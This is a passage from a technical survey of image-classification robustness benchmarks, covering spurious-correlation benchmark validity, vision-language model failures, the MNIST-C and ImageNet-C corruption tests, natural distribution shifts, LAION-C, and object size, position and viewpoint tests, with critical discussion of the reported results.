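Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, looked at published results for 22 methods and found that these benchmarks often rank methods differently. The rankings should roughly match if the benchmarks all measured how well a method deals with spurious correlations. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in different surroundings, were negatively correlated. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++.

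They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem for a method to solve.
- Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark must agree most with others that pose a similar problem.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, Bell and colleagues introduce a statistic, *K*, for how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model in the ordinary way (*M*<sub>ERM</sub>) and a second with extra weight on images from small groups (*M*<sub>RW</sub>), so that using the cue costs it more. *K* compares the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels *Y* for the images *X* in the worst test group:

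$$K=\log\frac{P\left(Y\mid X,\,M_{RW}\right)}{P\left(Y\mid X,\,M_{ERM}\right)}$$

For example, if the group were a single image and the reweighted model gave the correct label a probability of 0.6 while the ordinary model gave it 0.2, *K* would be the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A value near 0 means reweighting makes little difference, so the cue is probably not what makes the task hard. Unlike a count of how often cue and label occur together, *K* also depends on how easily a model can learn each of them. For instance, a network that sees only grey images can't use the tint in Coloured MNIST, however well the tint predicts the label.

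The table shows ten of the benchmarks. Both spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, one across groups with ordinary training and the other across methods. The last column measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others declines as the difference in *K* grows, and higher is better. Bell and colleagues added two benchmarks as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants has photographs from Asia and Europe, where the continent is too hard to recognise to be a useful cue.

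| | *K* | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
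| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG, objects in nine classes | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

CelebA and Coloured MNIST meet all three requirements, while ImageNetBG, a dataset of natural photographs, meets none. Ordinary training does about equally well on all of ImageNetBG's groups, and the methods score almost the same on it. Rich textures and varied backgrounds are therefore not enough to make a dataset a valid test.

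ImageNet networks do use backgrounds, but ImageNetBG doesn't reveal this because it combines unaltered pictures with a worst-group score. Moayeri and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found the effect with versions of nearly the same pictures, by moving objects onto new backgrounds and measuring the change in accuracy.

The requirements have weaknesses too. Bell and colleagues set no numerical thresholds. They judge that Animals vs. Plants, with a spread of 3.0, separates the methods well enough, but that ImageNetBG, with a spread of 2.2, does not. Animals vs. Plants also passes the first requirement, even though they designed it to have no usable cue. Groups can evidently differ in accuracy for other reasons, such as some animals being harder to recognise.

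Agreement between benchmarks is also limited evidence that they are valid. Waterbirds, Citybirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST all have two classes and one labelled cue with two values. They may agree partly because they share these simplifications, so a method could do well on all four and still fail on UrbanCars. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47, the lowest of any benchmark, but it and Waterbirds probably measure different things, so their disagreement does not prove either of them wrong.

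Bell and colleagues suggest computing *K* for a new problem and choosing the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest *K*. In their trial on eight datasets, the method chosen this way beat the one with the best average over all benchmarks on six, but the average gain was only about a third of a percentage point. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, whatever its statistics, because an outside annotator sorted the people in it into two genders.

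### Vision-language models

In most of these tests, researchers train a network on a dataset skewed to contain a misleading cue, then check whether the network learned it. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, have already been trained on enormous collections, and nobody can list all the correlations in them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o and human annotators picked out 194 mistakes that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day.

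To check each suspected cue, they generated ten images with it and ten without. They kept a case if at least one of three models did 30 percentage points worse with the cue, which left 124. All 15 models they tested did worse than chance (40.7%) on the original 124 questions, with the best scoring 37.9%. On other questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

Selection explains some of that gap, because the set contains only questions that a strong model had already got wrong. GPT-4o's own score of 15% is not very informative for the same reason. The generated images with the cue are a fairer test, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini got about half of them right. All these models are out of date, so the scores do not show how well current ones would do.

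The fine-tuning results are more likely to last. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on generated images for some of the cues and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original questions for unseen cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it had learned something more general than a list of cues to ignore. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Context often helps identify what a picture shows, so a model that learns to rely less on it loses some useful information.

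*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) searches for spurious cues automatically in real photographs. For each kind of object, GPT-4 suggests things that often appear with it, and an object detector ranks the photographs by how clearly they show each one. A vision-language model then answers whether the object is present in the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking. For example, Llama 3.2 recognised a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes but only 83% of photographs with unusual settings.

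An updated version of the study includes Qwen3.5, a model from 2026. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it recognised objects in 96.9% of photographs with the strongest cue and 86.4% of those without it. When the object was absent, the model reported seeing it in 6.8% of photographs with the cue and 0.3% of those without. The problem persisted in older models even when they were told what the misleading cue was.

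These gaps may be somewhat too large. Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest gap for each object, and the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. Photographs without the usual cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as the object being smaller or partly hidden. The researchers warn against using the results to rank models, since each model has its own set of cues.

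They consider CelebA and Waterbirds too easy for vision-language models not trained on those tasks. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP was no less accurate on blond men, though two versions of CLIP did badly on Waterbirds. In SpuriVerse, 70% of the cases involve either objects that usually occur together or an eye-catching distraction from the right answer. A centred digit on an empty background cannot reproduce either problem.

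## Corruption and texture-shift tests on digits and on natural images

How hard a corruption test is depends partly on how much information the corruption can remove from the image. A digit is little more than an outline, while a photograph also contains fine detail that a classifier may rely on.

### Fifteen corruptions of the MNIST digits

The best-known corruption test for digits is Mu and Gilmer's *MNIST-C* (2019). They applied 31 corruptions to the MNIST test images, each strong enough to lower a network's accuracy but weak enough to leave the digits readable. They kept 15 that looked different from one another and caused different errors. Seven of these, including fog, motion blur and impulse noise (random pixels turned black or white), come from a benchmark for photographs. The others include shifting or rotating the digit, drawing a zigzag across it, inverting a stripe down the middle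 of the image, and replacing the digit with its edges.

The simplest score is the average accuracy over the 15 corrupted test sets. Mu and Gilmer also compute a relative error, which compares how much a corruption *c* harms a classifier *f* with how much it harms a baseline *b*:

$$\mathrm{relative\ CE}_c=\frac{E_c^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f}{E_c^b-E_{\text{clean}}^b}$$

*E* is the share of digits misclassified. The relative mean corruption error (relative mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions, and the baseline scores 100%.

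Mu and Gilmer tested an ordinary convolutional network and five models with published defences against adversarial examples. The table includes three of the five: Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, a capsule network (a design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together), and Schott and colleagues' classifier, which models how each digit looks. The table's averages leave out the clean digits, which Mu and Gilmer included in theirs.

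| | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Capsule network | Model of each digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 85.5% | 97.1% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 93.5% | 90.6% | 82.5% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 98.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 16.3% | 52.1% |
| Stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
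| Zigzag | 91.8% | 70.1% | 83.8% | 96.2% |
| Edges only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 78.5% | 62.8% |
| Average of all 15 | 90.7% | 78.8% | 76.1% | 81.4% |

All five defended models did worse on average than the undefended one, and the three with adversarial training made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors. Five corruptions (brightness, impulse noise, stripes, fog and zigzags) account for 94% of the gap between Madry and colleagues' network and the undefended one. On the other ten, its accuracy is only one point lower on average.

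Mu and Gilmer attribute the poor results of adversarial training to the thresholds that networks trained this way learn on near-binary digits. Brightening an image lightens its black background, and once the background passes the threshold, the network can no longer distinguish it from ink. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels fully black or white, so a threshold doesn't remove the noise. Shot noise imitates random variation in the arrival of light, which is smaller where there is less light, so a black background stays black. This probably explains why shot noise barely affected any of the models.

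Relative mCE makes the failure look larger than it is. Madry and colleagues' network scores 449%, and brightness alone accounts for 42% of that score. The ordinary network loses only 1.9 points on brightened digits, and the metric divides by that small loss, which inflates the result. Without brightness, the score would be 279%.

Relative mCE also ignores errors on clean images. A classifier that gave every digit the same label would score 0%, because corruption could not increase its error rate. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) reports a relative mCE of 34.1% for a brain-inspired method, compared with 99.9% for a ResNet-18. But the method misclassifies 11.7% of clean digits, about as many as the linear classifier in LeCun and colleagues' list. Zhang acknowledges this trade-off. These results are also not comparable with those in the table, because Zhang's MNIST-C is a different dataset, made by applying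 corruptions designed for photographs to MNIST.

Training on corrupted digits helps mainly with the corruptions used in training. Mu and Gilmer trained the ordinary network further on 30 of their 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, although accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56% to 87% and accuracy on stripes fell from 91% to 75%. When they trained on all 31 corruptions, the average was 98.0%. A high score is therefore weak evidence of robustness to new corruptions if the model has trained on the ones in the test.

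### What a corruption can destroy

Digits contain almost no fine detail, so they stay recognisable when it is removed. A slight blur turns the edges of a stroke grey but leaves its shape visible. Blur does serious harm only when it is wide enough to close the loop of a 6 or merge neighbouring strokes. JPEG compression and pixelation also remove mainly fine detail. Mu and Gilmer had both among their 31 candidate corruptions but included neither in the final 15.

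A digit loses information when its outline changes, for example when a line crosses it or part of a stroke disappears. Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) suggest that general image corruptions may not adequately represent such changes to a character's structure. Their benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, *uTHCD-C*, therefore adds stroke thinning to nine standard corruptions. They reduce each character to a skeleton one pixel wide and then thicken it again, by less at higher severities.

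In photographs, fine detail alone can be enough to identify an object. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, filtered ImageNet photographs to keep only the highest frequencies, then trained and tested networks on them. The networks exceeded 50% accuracy using detail that people could hardly see. When only the lowest frequencies remained and the pictures looked like blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

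Noise and many kinds of blur mostly affect high frequencies, so they can hide detail that a network uses, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy under all types of noise and many types of blur, but it made fog and contrast changes more harmful. Accuracy under the most severe contrast change fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

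Adversarial training makes fog more harmful on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so thresholds can't be the whole reason for the result on digits. Impulse noise is better evidence for the threshold explanation, because adversarial training helps against it on CIFAR-10 but lowers accuracy on noisy MNIST digits by 38 points. Adversarial training also often helps against blur on CIFAR-10, but it changes accuracy on blurred MNIST digits by less than a point, perhaps because digits have so little fine detail for a network to stop using.

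Frequency doesn't fully explain how well a network handles a corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting it to cope better with fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% after ordinary training.

### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R

MNIST-C follows the design of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather or lighting, and four digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity *s*, which makes 75 test sets. Because some corruptions are harder than others, the score divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

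$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. On clean photographs, ResNet-50 had an error of 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors. Its mCE was 76.7%, meaning it made only about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of gains in accuracy had brought almost no gain in relative robustness. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) still uses the score, applying it to vision-language models with 49 types of image change.

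ImageNet-R tests a larger change in texture. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 paintings, sculptures, embroideries, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's creators told annotators to choose only photographs, so most renditions are new to a network trained on ImageNet alone. The table gives error rates for the same 200 classes.

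| | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| Training on repainted photographs | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |

AugMix combines simple image edits at random, and DeepAugment passes each training image through another network while disturbing that network's calculations. Together they reduce the error on renditions by nearly 11 percentage points. Adversarial training narrows the gap in error between photographs and renditions from 56 points to 43.5, but only because it makes the network much worse on photographs.

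Hendrycks and colleagues say the gains from training on distorted images support the view that networks rely too much on texture. The results fit that view but do not isolate the effect of texture, because an image of an origami bird also differs from a photo of a real one in outline, colour and background.

### Whether synthetic tests predict natural shifts

Synthetic corruptions are useful mainly if they predict how models perform on new, unaltered pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues examined this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the new set, but the first loses much less accuracy.

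They therefore define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where acc<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on the standard test set and acc<sub>2</sub> is accuracy on the new one. β is the accuracy on the new set that they would expect from an ordinary model with the same acc<sub>1</sub>, based on a line fitted to 78 such models. A method that merely makes a model more accurate moves it along the line and leaves ρ at zero.

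One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Few methods helped on the natural tests apart from training on much more data, and even that had small and uneven effects. In the best case, 300 million extra images reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model trained on the same images did slightly worse than expected.

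The correlation is low partly because effective robustness varied by only about three points on ImageNetV2, which left little variation to predict, whereas it varied by roughly 20 points or more on corruptions. The study is still strong evidence against treating an average corruption score as a measure of general robustness.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* reached a more favourable conclusion about synthetic tests. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, including larger networks, pretraining and varied training images. But they also tested networks on Google Street View pictures of shops. A network trained on shops in the United States, Mexico and Canada had an error of 27.2% on new pictures from those countries and 56.7% on pictures from France. The best of four ways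 of altering the training images reduced the error on the French pictures only to 55.4%.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Performance on artificial blur can predict performance on real blur, and training on distorted textures can help with paintings, but neither prepares a network for unfamiliar shopfronts. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix improved effective robustness on ImageNet-R by 11.2 points. An artificial test seems most useful when the natural change is of a similar kind. Neither study included digits, so they provide no evidence that a gain on MNIST-C carries over to natural changes.

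*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car or something else. It reports a very strong correlation between performance on artificial corruptions and on real pictures taken at night or in bad weather, which agrees with the result for blurry photographs. However, the correlation is between raw scores, so some of it could arise because models that are better overall score higher on both.

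### Tracing errors to texture in real photographs

Renditions and corruptions change many things at once, and the cue-conflict pictures discussed earlier are artificial. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) instead tried to link texture to errors on ordinary photographs. They first ran an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on 362,880 generated pictures of textures in 56 categories, such as striped, fluffy and grid. The network labeled more than 25,000 of them as objects with over 96% confidence.

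From these answers, they computed a Texture Association Value for each texture *i* and object class *j*:

$$\mathrm{TAV}_{ij}=P(j\mid i)\,(1-H_i)\;P(i\mid j)\,(1-H_j)$$

*P*(*j* | *i*) is the share of pictures with texture *i* that the network labels as *j*, and *P*(*i* | *j*) is the share of pictures labelled *j* that have texture *i*. The entropies *H* are high when pictures with one texture get many labels or when one label is given to pictures with many textures. If the network labelled every striped picture "zebra" and gave that label to no other picture, all four factors would be 1.

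The method identified the texture in a photograph by comparing the network's probabilities for that photograph with its associations for each texture and picking the closest match. Ten students then chose one of four textures for each of 200 photographs. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed".

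By this measure, networks were up to 66 points more accurate on photographs that had the most common texture for their class. Hoak and colleagues then examined ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, often with high confidence. In over 90% of them, the identified texture differed from the most common one for the correct class. In up to 60%, it matched the most common texture for the class the network wrongly predicted. Hoak and colleagues conclude that misleading textures explain these errors.

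This result comes partly from the method itself, which infers the texture from the network's own answer. If the network wrongly calls a photograph a honeycomb, its probabilities will resemble those for textures it associates with honeycombs, whatever the photograph shows. Even a texture picked at random from 56 would differ from the usual one about 98% of the time, so a mismatch in over 90% of cases is not surprising. The students checked the method only on ordinary validation photographs. A better test would be to ask people to name the textures in ImageNet-A, or to change a texture and see whether the network's answer changes.

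The way ImageNet-A's pictures were chosen also affects how models score on it. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The set therefore partly measures how closely a model resembles the one used to choose the pictures.

### Corruptions that models have already seen

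ImageNet's photographs are fairly clean, so most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are new to a network trained on them. Many newer models are trained on huge web collections such as LAION, which already contain blurry, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows whether such a model can handle images unlike those it was trained on.

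*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that SynCLR, trained on generated pictures, was more accurate on clean images than MoCo v3, trained on real ones (80.5% compared with 76.7%). Under shot noise, SynCLR's accuracy fell to 43.2%, while MoCo v3's fell only to 57.1%. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that real photographs already contain such flaws.

Web-trained models do well on shifted tests only partly because they have seen similar pictures in training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested CLIP trained without pictures that were closer to the test images than anything in ImageNet. CLIP still did better on sketches than similarity alone could explain, and the paper suggests that large, varied training data teach more general features.

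Li and colleagues designed six highly artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to make a test that is new to web-trained models. They applied the distortions to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
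| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short coloured lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts pieces of the picture and its colour channels sideways | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares lighter and darker | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and other shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
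| Stickers | Covers it with small pieces of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

In the laboratory comparison, nineteen students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds in a darkened booth, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a bonus for high accuracy. The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best human scores and 47.0% for the average person. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. In earlier studies, people had done far better than the best models on distorted pictures.

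Each student worked with only two of the distortions, so about six people saw each distortion. The overall score for the best person averages the best score on each distortion, so it probably combines several people. People's small leads on mosaics and glitched pictures could be due to chance, since each is based on about 300 answers. The models' leads on the other distortions, apart from vertical lines, are too large to be due to chance.

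A model that beats people at this task does not necessarily recognise objects better. At the highest strength, the stickers and shapes hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background. A model that infers a boat from a strip of water is marked correct here, but it could fail when the boat is on a trailer. The models' mistakes also differed considerably from people's.

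The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new is reasonable but not conclusive. Li and colleagues compared image collections using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections are in a network's features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The researchers also note that models do worse on LAION-C, but they had tuned its highest strength so that either people or a standard model could only guess. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist on the web, so the distortions are better described as rare than as unseen.

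ImageNet-C has become a weaker test because training data changed, not because its pictures lack variety. It is still a fair test of how a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs handles new corruptions. MNIST is limited by its images, since flat digits have no fine texture for a corruption to remove, whatever the training data. LAION-C could also become a weaker test if pictures like its own become common in training sets. When Li and colleagues trained a large model on ImageNet photographs with LAION-C's six distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics.

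## Tests that vary object size, position and pose

Corruption tests change an image's pixels but mostly leave the object where it was. A network trained on centred digits never has to find the object or recognise it from farther away. Aligned CelebA faces vary somewhat in pose, but their size and position are nearly the same in every picture. Good results on either dataset therefore don't show how well a classifier would work if the photographer stepped back, aimed to one side or walked around the object.

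### How much of the frame an object fills

An object's share of the frame is proportional to the square of its width. In an image 224 pixels wide and high, a square object 112 pixels wide covers a quarter of the frame, with three background pixels for every object pixel. One 56 pixels wide covers a sixteenth, with 15 for every object pixel. Unlike a blank wall, most backgrounds contain clues about the object, so when the object is small, most of the evidence comes from the background.

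Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measure this share for each ImageNet class with a size score. For *N* objects, each in a bounding box (the smallest upright rectangle around it) of height *h* and width *w*, in images of height *H* and width *W*, it is essentially

$$S=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{h_j\,w_j}{H_j\,W_j}$$

In ImageNet, an object's bounding box covers about half of the image on average, and most objects are near the middle. An MNIST digit fits in a 20 by 20 pixel box within a 28 by 28 image, so its box covers at most 51% of the image. This is close to the ImageNet average, but MNIST lacks ImageNet's variation in object size.

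Fatima and colleagues also erased the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with plausible background, and had a network classify what remained. Classes with smaller and less centred objects tended to be easier to guess from the background alone, though the correlation was weak.

### Small objects on the wrong background

To vary size, position and background together, they built Hard-Spurious-ImageNet in four steps:

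1. Cut out the bounding box around the object.
2. Fill the hole and resize the background to 224 by 224 pixels.
3. Resize the box to 56, 84 or 112 pixels square.
4. Paste it into the centre or the top right corner, either on its own background or on one from a random photograph.

This makes 12 groups of images. The table gives the accuracy of five pretrained networks on six of them.

| | Unaltered photographs | 112 px, centre, own background | 112 px, centre, random background | 112 px, corner, random background | 56 px, centre, own background | 56 px, centre, random background | 56 px, corner, random background |
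|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 60.9% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 45.8% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| CoAtNet | 83.6% | 72.7% | 45.5% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Hiera | 84.5% | 74.1% | 47.3% | 37.8% | 49.5% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| MViTv2 | 83.8% | 70.5% | 48.0% | 37.8% | 41.4% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

Object size affects accuracy more than position does. Halving the width of a centred object on a random background lowers the networks' accuracy by 40 to 47 points, while moving an object to the corner never lowers it by more than 17 points at any size. The background also matters more when the object is smaller. Replacing an object's own background with a random one lowers accuracy by 12 to 27 points when the object is 112 pixels wide, but by 34 to 45 points when it is 56 pixels wide.

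The comparison somewhat understates the effect of position, because a large object has less room to move. A 112-pixel object placed in the corner still reaches the middle of the image. Fatima and colleagues also tested only one corner. Position can matter a great deal when the background is misleading enough. In a second version of the dataset, they pasted nine breeds of dog and a box turtle onto backgrounds that strongly suggest another class, such as canoe or volleyball. ConvNeXt's accuracy on 112-pixel objects then fell from 45.4% in the centre to 17.0% in the corner.

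Shrinking an object also removes detail, but this explains only part of the failure. When Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from all 12 groups, its accuracy on the hardest group rose from 6.8% to 54.5%. A 56-pixel object evidently contains enough detail for a network to recognise it more than half the time. But the fine-tuned network may have learned to detect pasted rectangles, which real photographs don't contain.

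Methods designed to counter spurious correlations helped little. Fatima and colleagues made a training set in which 80% of the images came from the easier groups. On the four hardest groups, ordinary fine-tuning reached 57.6%, DFR 59.8% and JTT only 46.5%. DFR had helped far more on CelebA, perhaps because images that break the spurious correlation are much rarer in CelebA's training set than the harder groups were in this one.

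### Earlier benchmarks and labelled factors

ObjectNet (Barbu and colleagues, 2019) controls object rotation, viewpoint and background. It varies position less. Fatima and colleagues cite a later study in which networks did best on ObjectNet when they saw a crop from the middle of the picture. SI-Score (Yung and colleagues, 2021) varies object size, location and rotation. Hard-Spurious-ImageNet extends this approach by also varying how misleading the background is.

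Another approach is to label the variation already present in photographs. For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical pictures of the same class. They marked which of 16 factors differed, including pose, size, lighting and texture. The main score compares a model's error rate on images with a given factor to its overall error rate:

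$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1-\text{accuracy on all images}}$$

One vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, misclassified 16% of all images. It misclassified about a third of the images that differed from typical ones mainly in texture, so its error ratio for texture was slightly above 2. Across about 2,200 models, the factors most associated with mistakes were texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes of a class.

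Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s with increasing amounts of data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Random changes to colour and brightness made the networks more robust to unusual colours and dark pictures, but less robust to changes in pose. Blurring helped with texture but also made the networks less robust to changes in pose. Random cropping helped with pose but made small objects harder to recognise.

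Colour changes had little effect on the error ratio for pose, which stayed near 0.8. A ratio below 1 means fewer mistakes than average, but this is poor evidence that models can handle rare poses, because the pose label is very broad. It covers position in the frame as well as pose, and annotators chose it for about 80% of the images. It applies to a dog that faces left as well as to one lying upside down. The analysis then kept only the factor that best matched the annotator's written description, so many images in the pose group may be fairly typical in other ways. For small objects, the ratio in the same experiments was roughly 1.5.

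Fatima and colleagues found a similar side effect. A stronger set of augmentations raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%, but lowered it from 46.6% to 36.4% on 112-pixel objects placed in the corner of a random background. They credit augmentation for ConvNeXt's lead over the other networks, but ConvNeXt had also been trained on a much larger version of ImageNet. Researchers who tested augmentation only on MNIST could not see a trade-off between colour and pose, because its digits have no colour and are always upright.

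### Size and viewpoint in CLIP

CLIP and similar models learn from far more varied images than ImageNet's, so one might expect them to handle changes in object size, position and pose better. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested 18 of these models on COVAR, a set of 396,000 images. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds. They made 11 further versions of every image, for instance by shifting, flipping or rescaling the object or showing it from a new viewpoint. The table gives accuracy for three of the models.

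| | New background only | Also shifted | Also rotated | Also flipped vertically | Also new viewpoint | Also rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 (lowest average) | 47.9% | 46.0% | 30.1% | 26.8% | 21.8% | 22.1% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 56.0% | 49.2% | 46.9% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels (highest average) | 65.2% | 65.5% | 61.7% | 55.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |

Shifting the object barely lowers scores, while changing its size or the viewpoint lowers even the best model's score by more than 25 points. The editing model may have distorted the objects, which could explain some of the errors.

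Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how many errors the background caused. They grouped similar patches of an image, hid one group at a time from the model, and measured how much the match between the image and the predicted label weakened. They attributed an error to the background if the resulting heat map overlapped more with the background than with the object. For the best model, the background accounted for 15.9% of errors when only the background was new, 30.4% when the object was also rescaled, and 16.8% when the viewpoint also changed.

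They conclude that rescaling makes models rely more on the background and that a new viewpoint exposes a different weakness. But they base this on shares of the errors, and the number of errors rises in both cases. As a share of all images, errors attributed to the background rise from 5.5% to 18.5% with rescaling and nearly double, to 10.6%, with a new viewpoint. The increase with rescaling may also be partly an artefact, because a blurry heat map overlaps more with the background when the object is small and the background fills more of the image.

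### Rotation in depth

Turning a digit on the page leaves all its strokes visible. Turning a solid object hides some of its surfaces and reveals others, and from some angles little of its structure remains. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, studied this in nine large pretrained models, including CLIP. They call a view unstable if moving the camera slightly changes the model's features a lot. For a view *v* with a set of neighbouring views *N*(*v*), the score is

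$$I(v)=\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}d\big(f(v),f(u)\big)$$

where *f* gives the model's features and *d* is the distance between two sets of features. They labelled the 3% of views with the highest scores unstable and then divided these into two clusters. One consists mostly of accidental views, which hide the object's structure, such as a painting seen edge-on. The other consists of views that are merely uncommon, such as a cushion from an odd angle.

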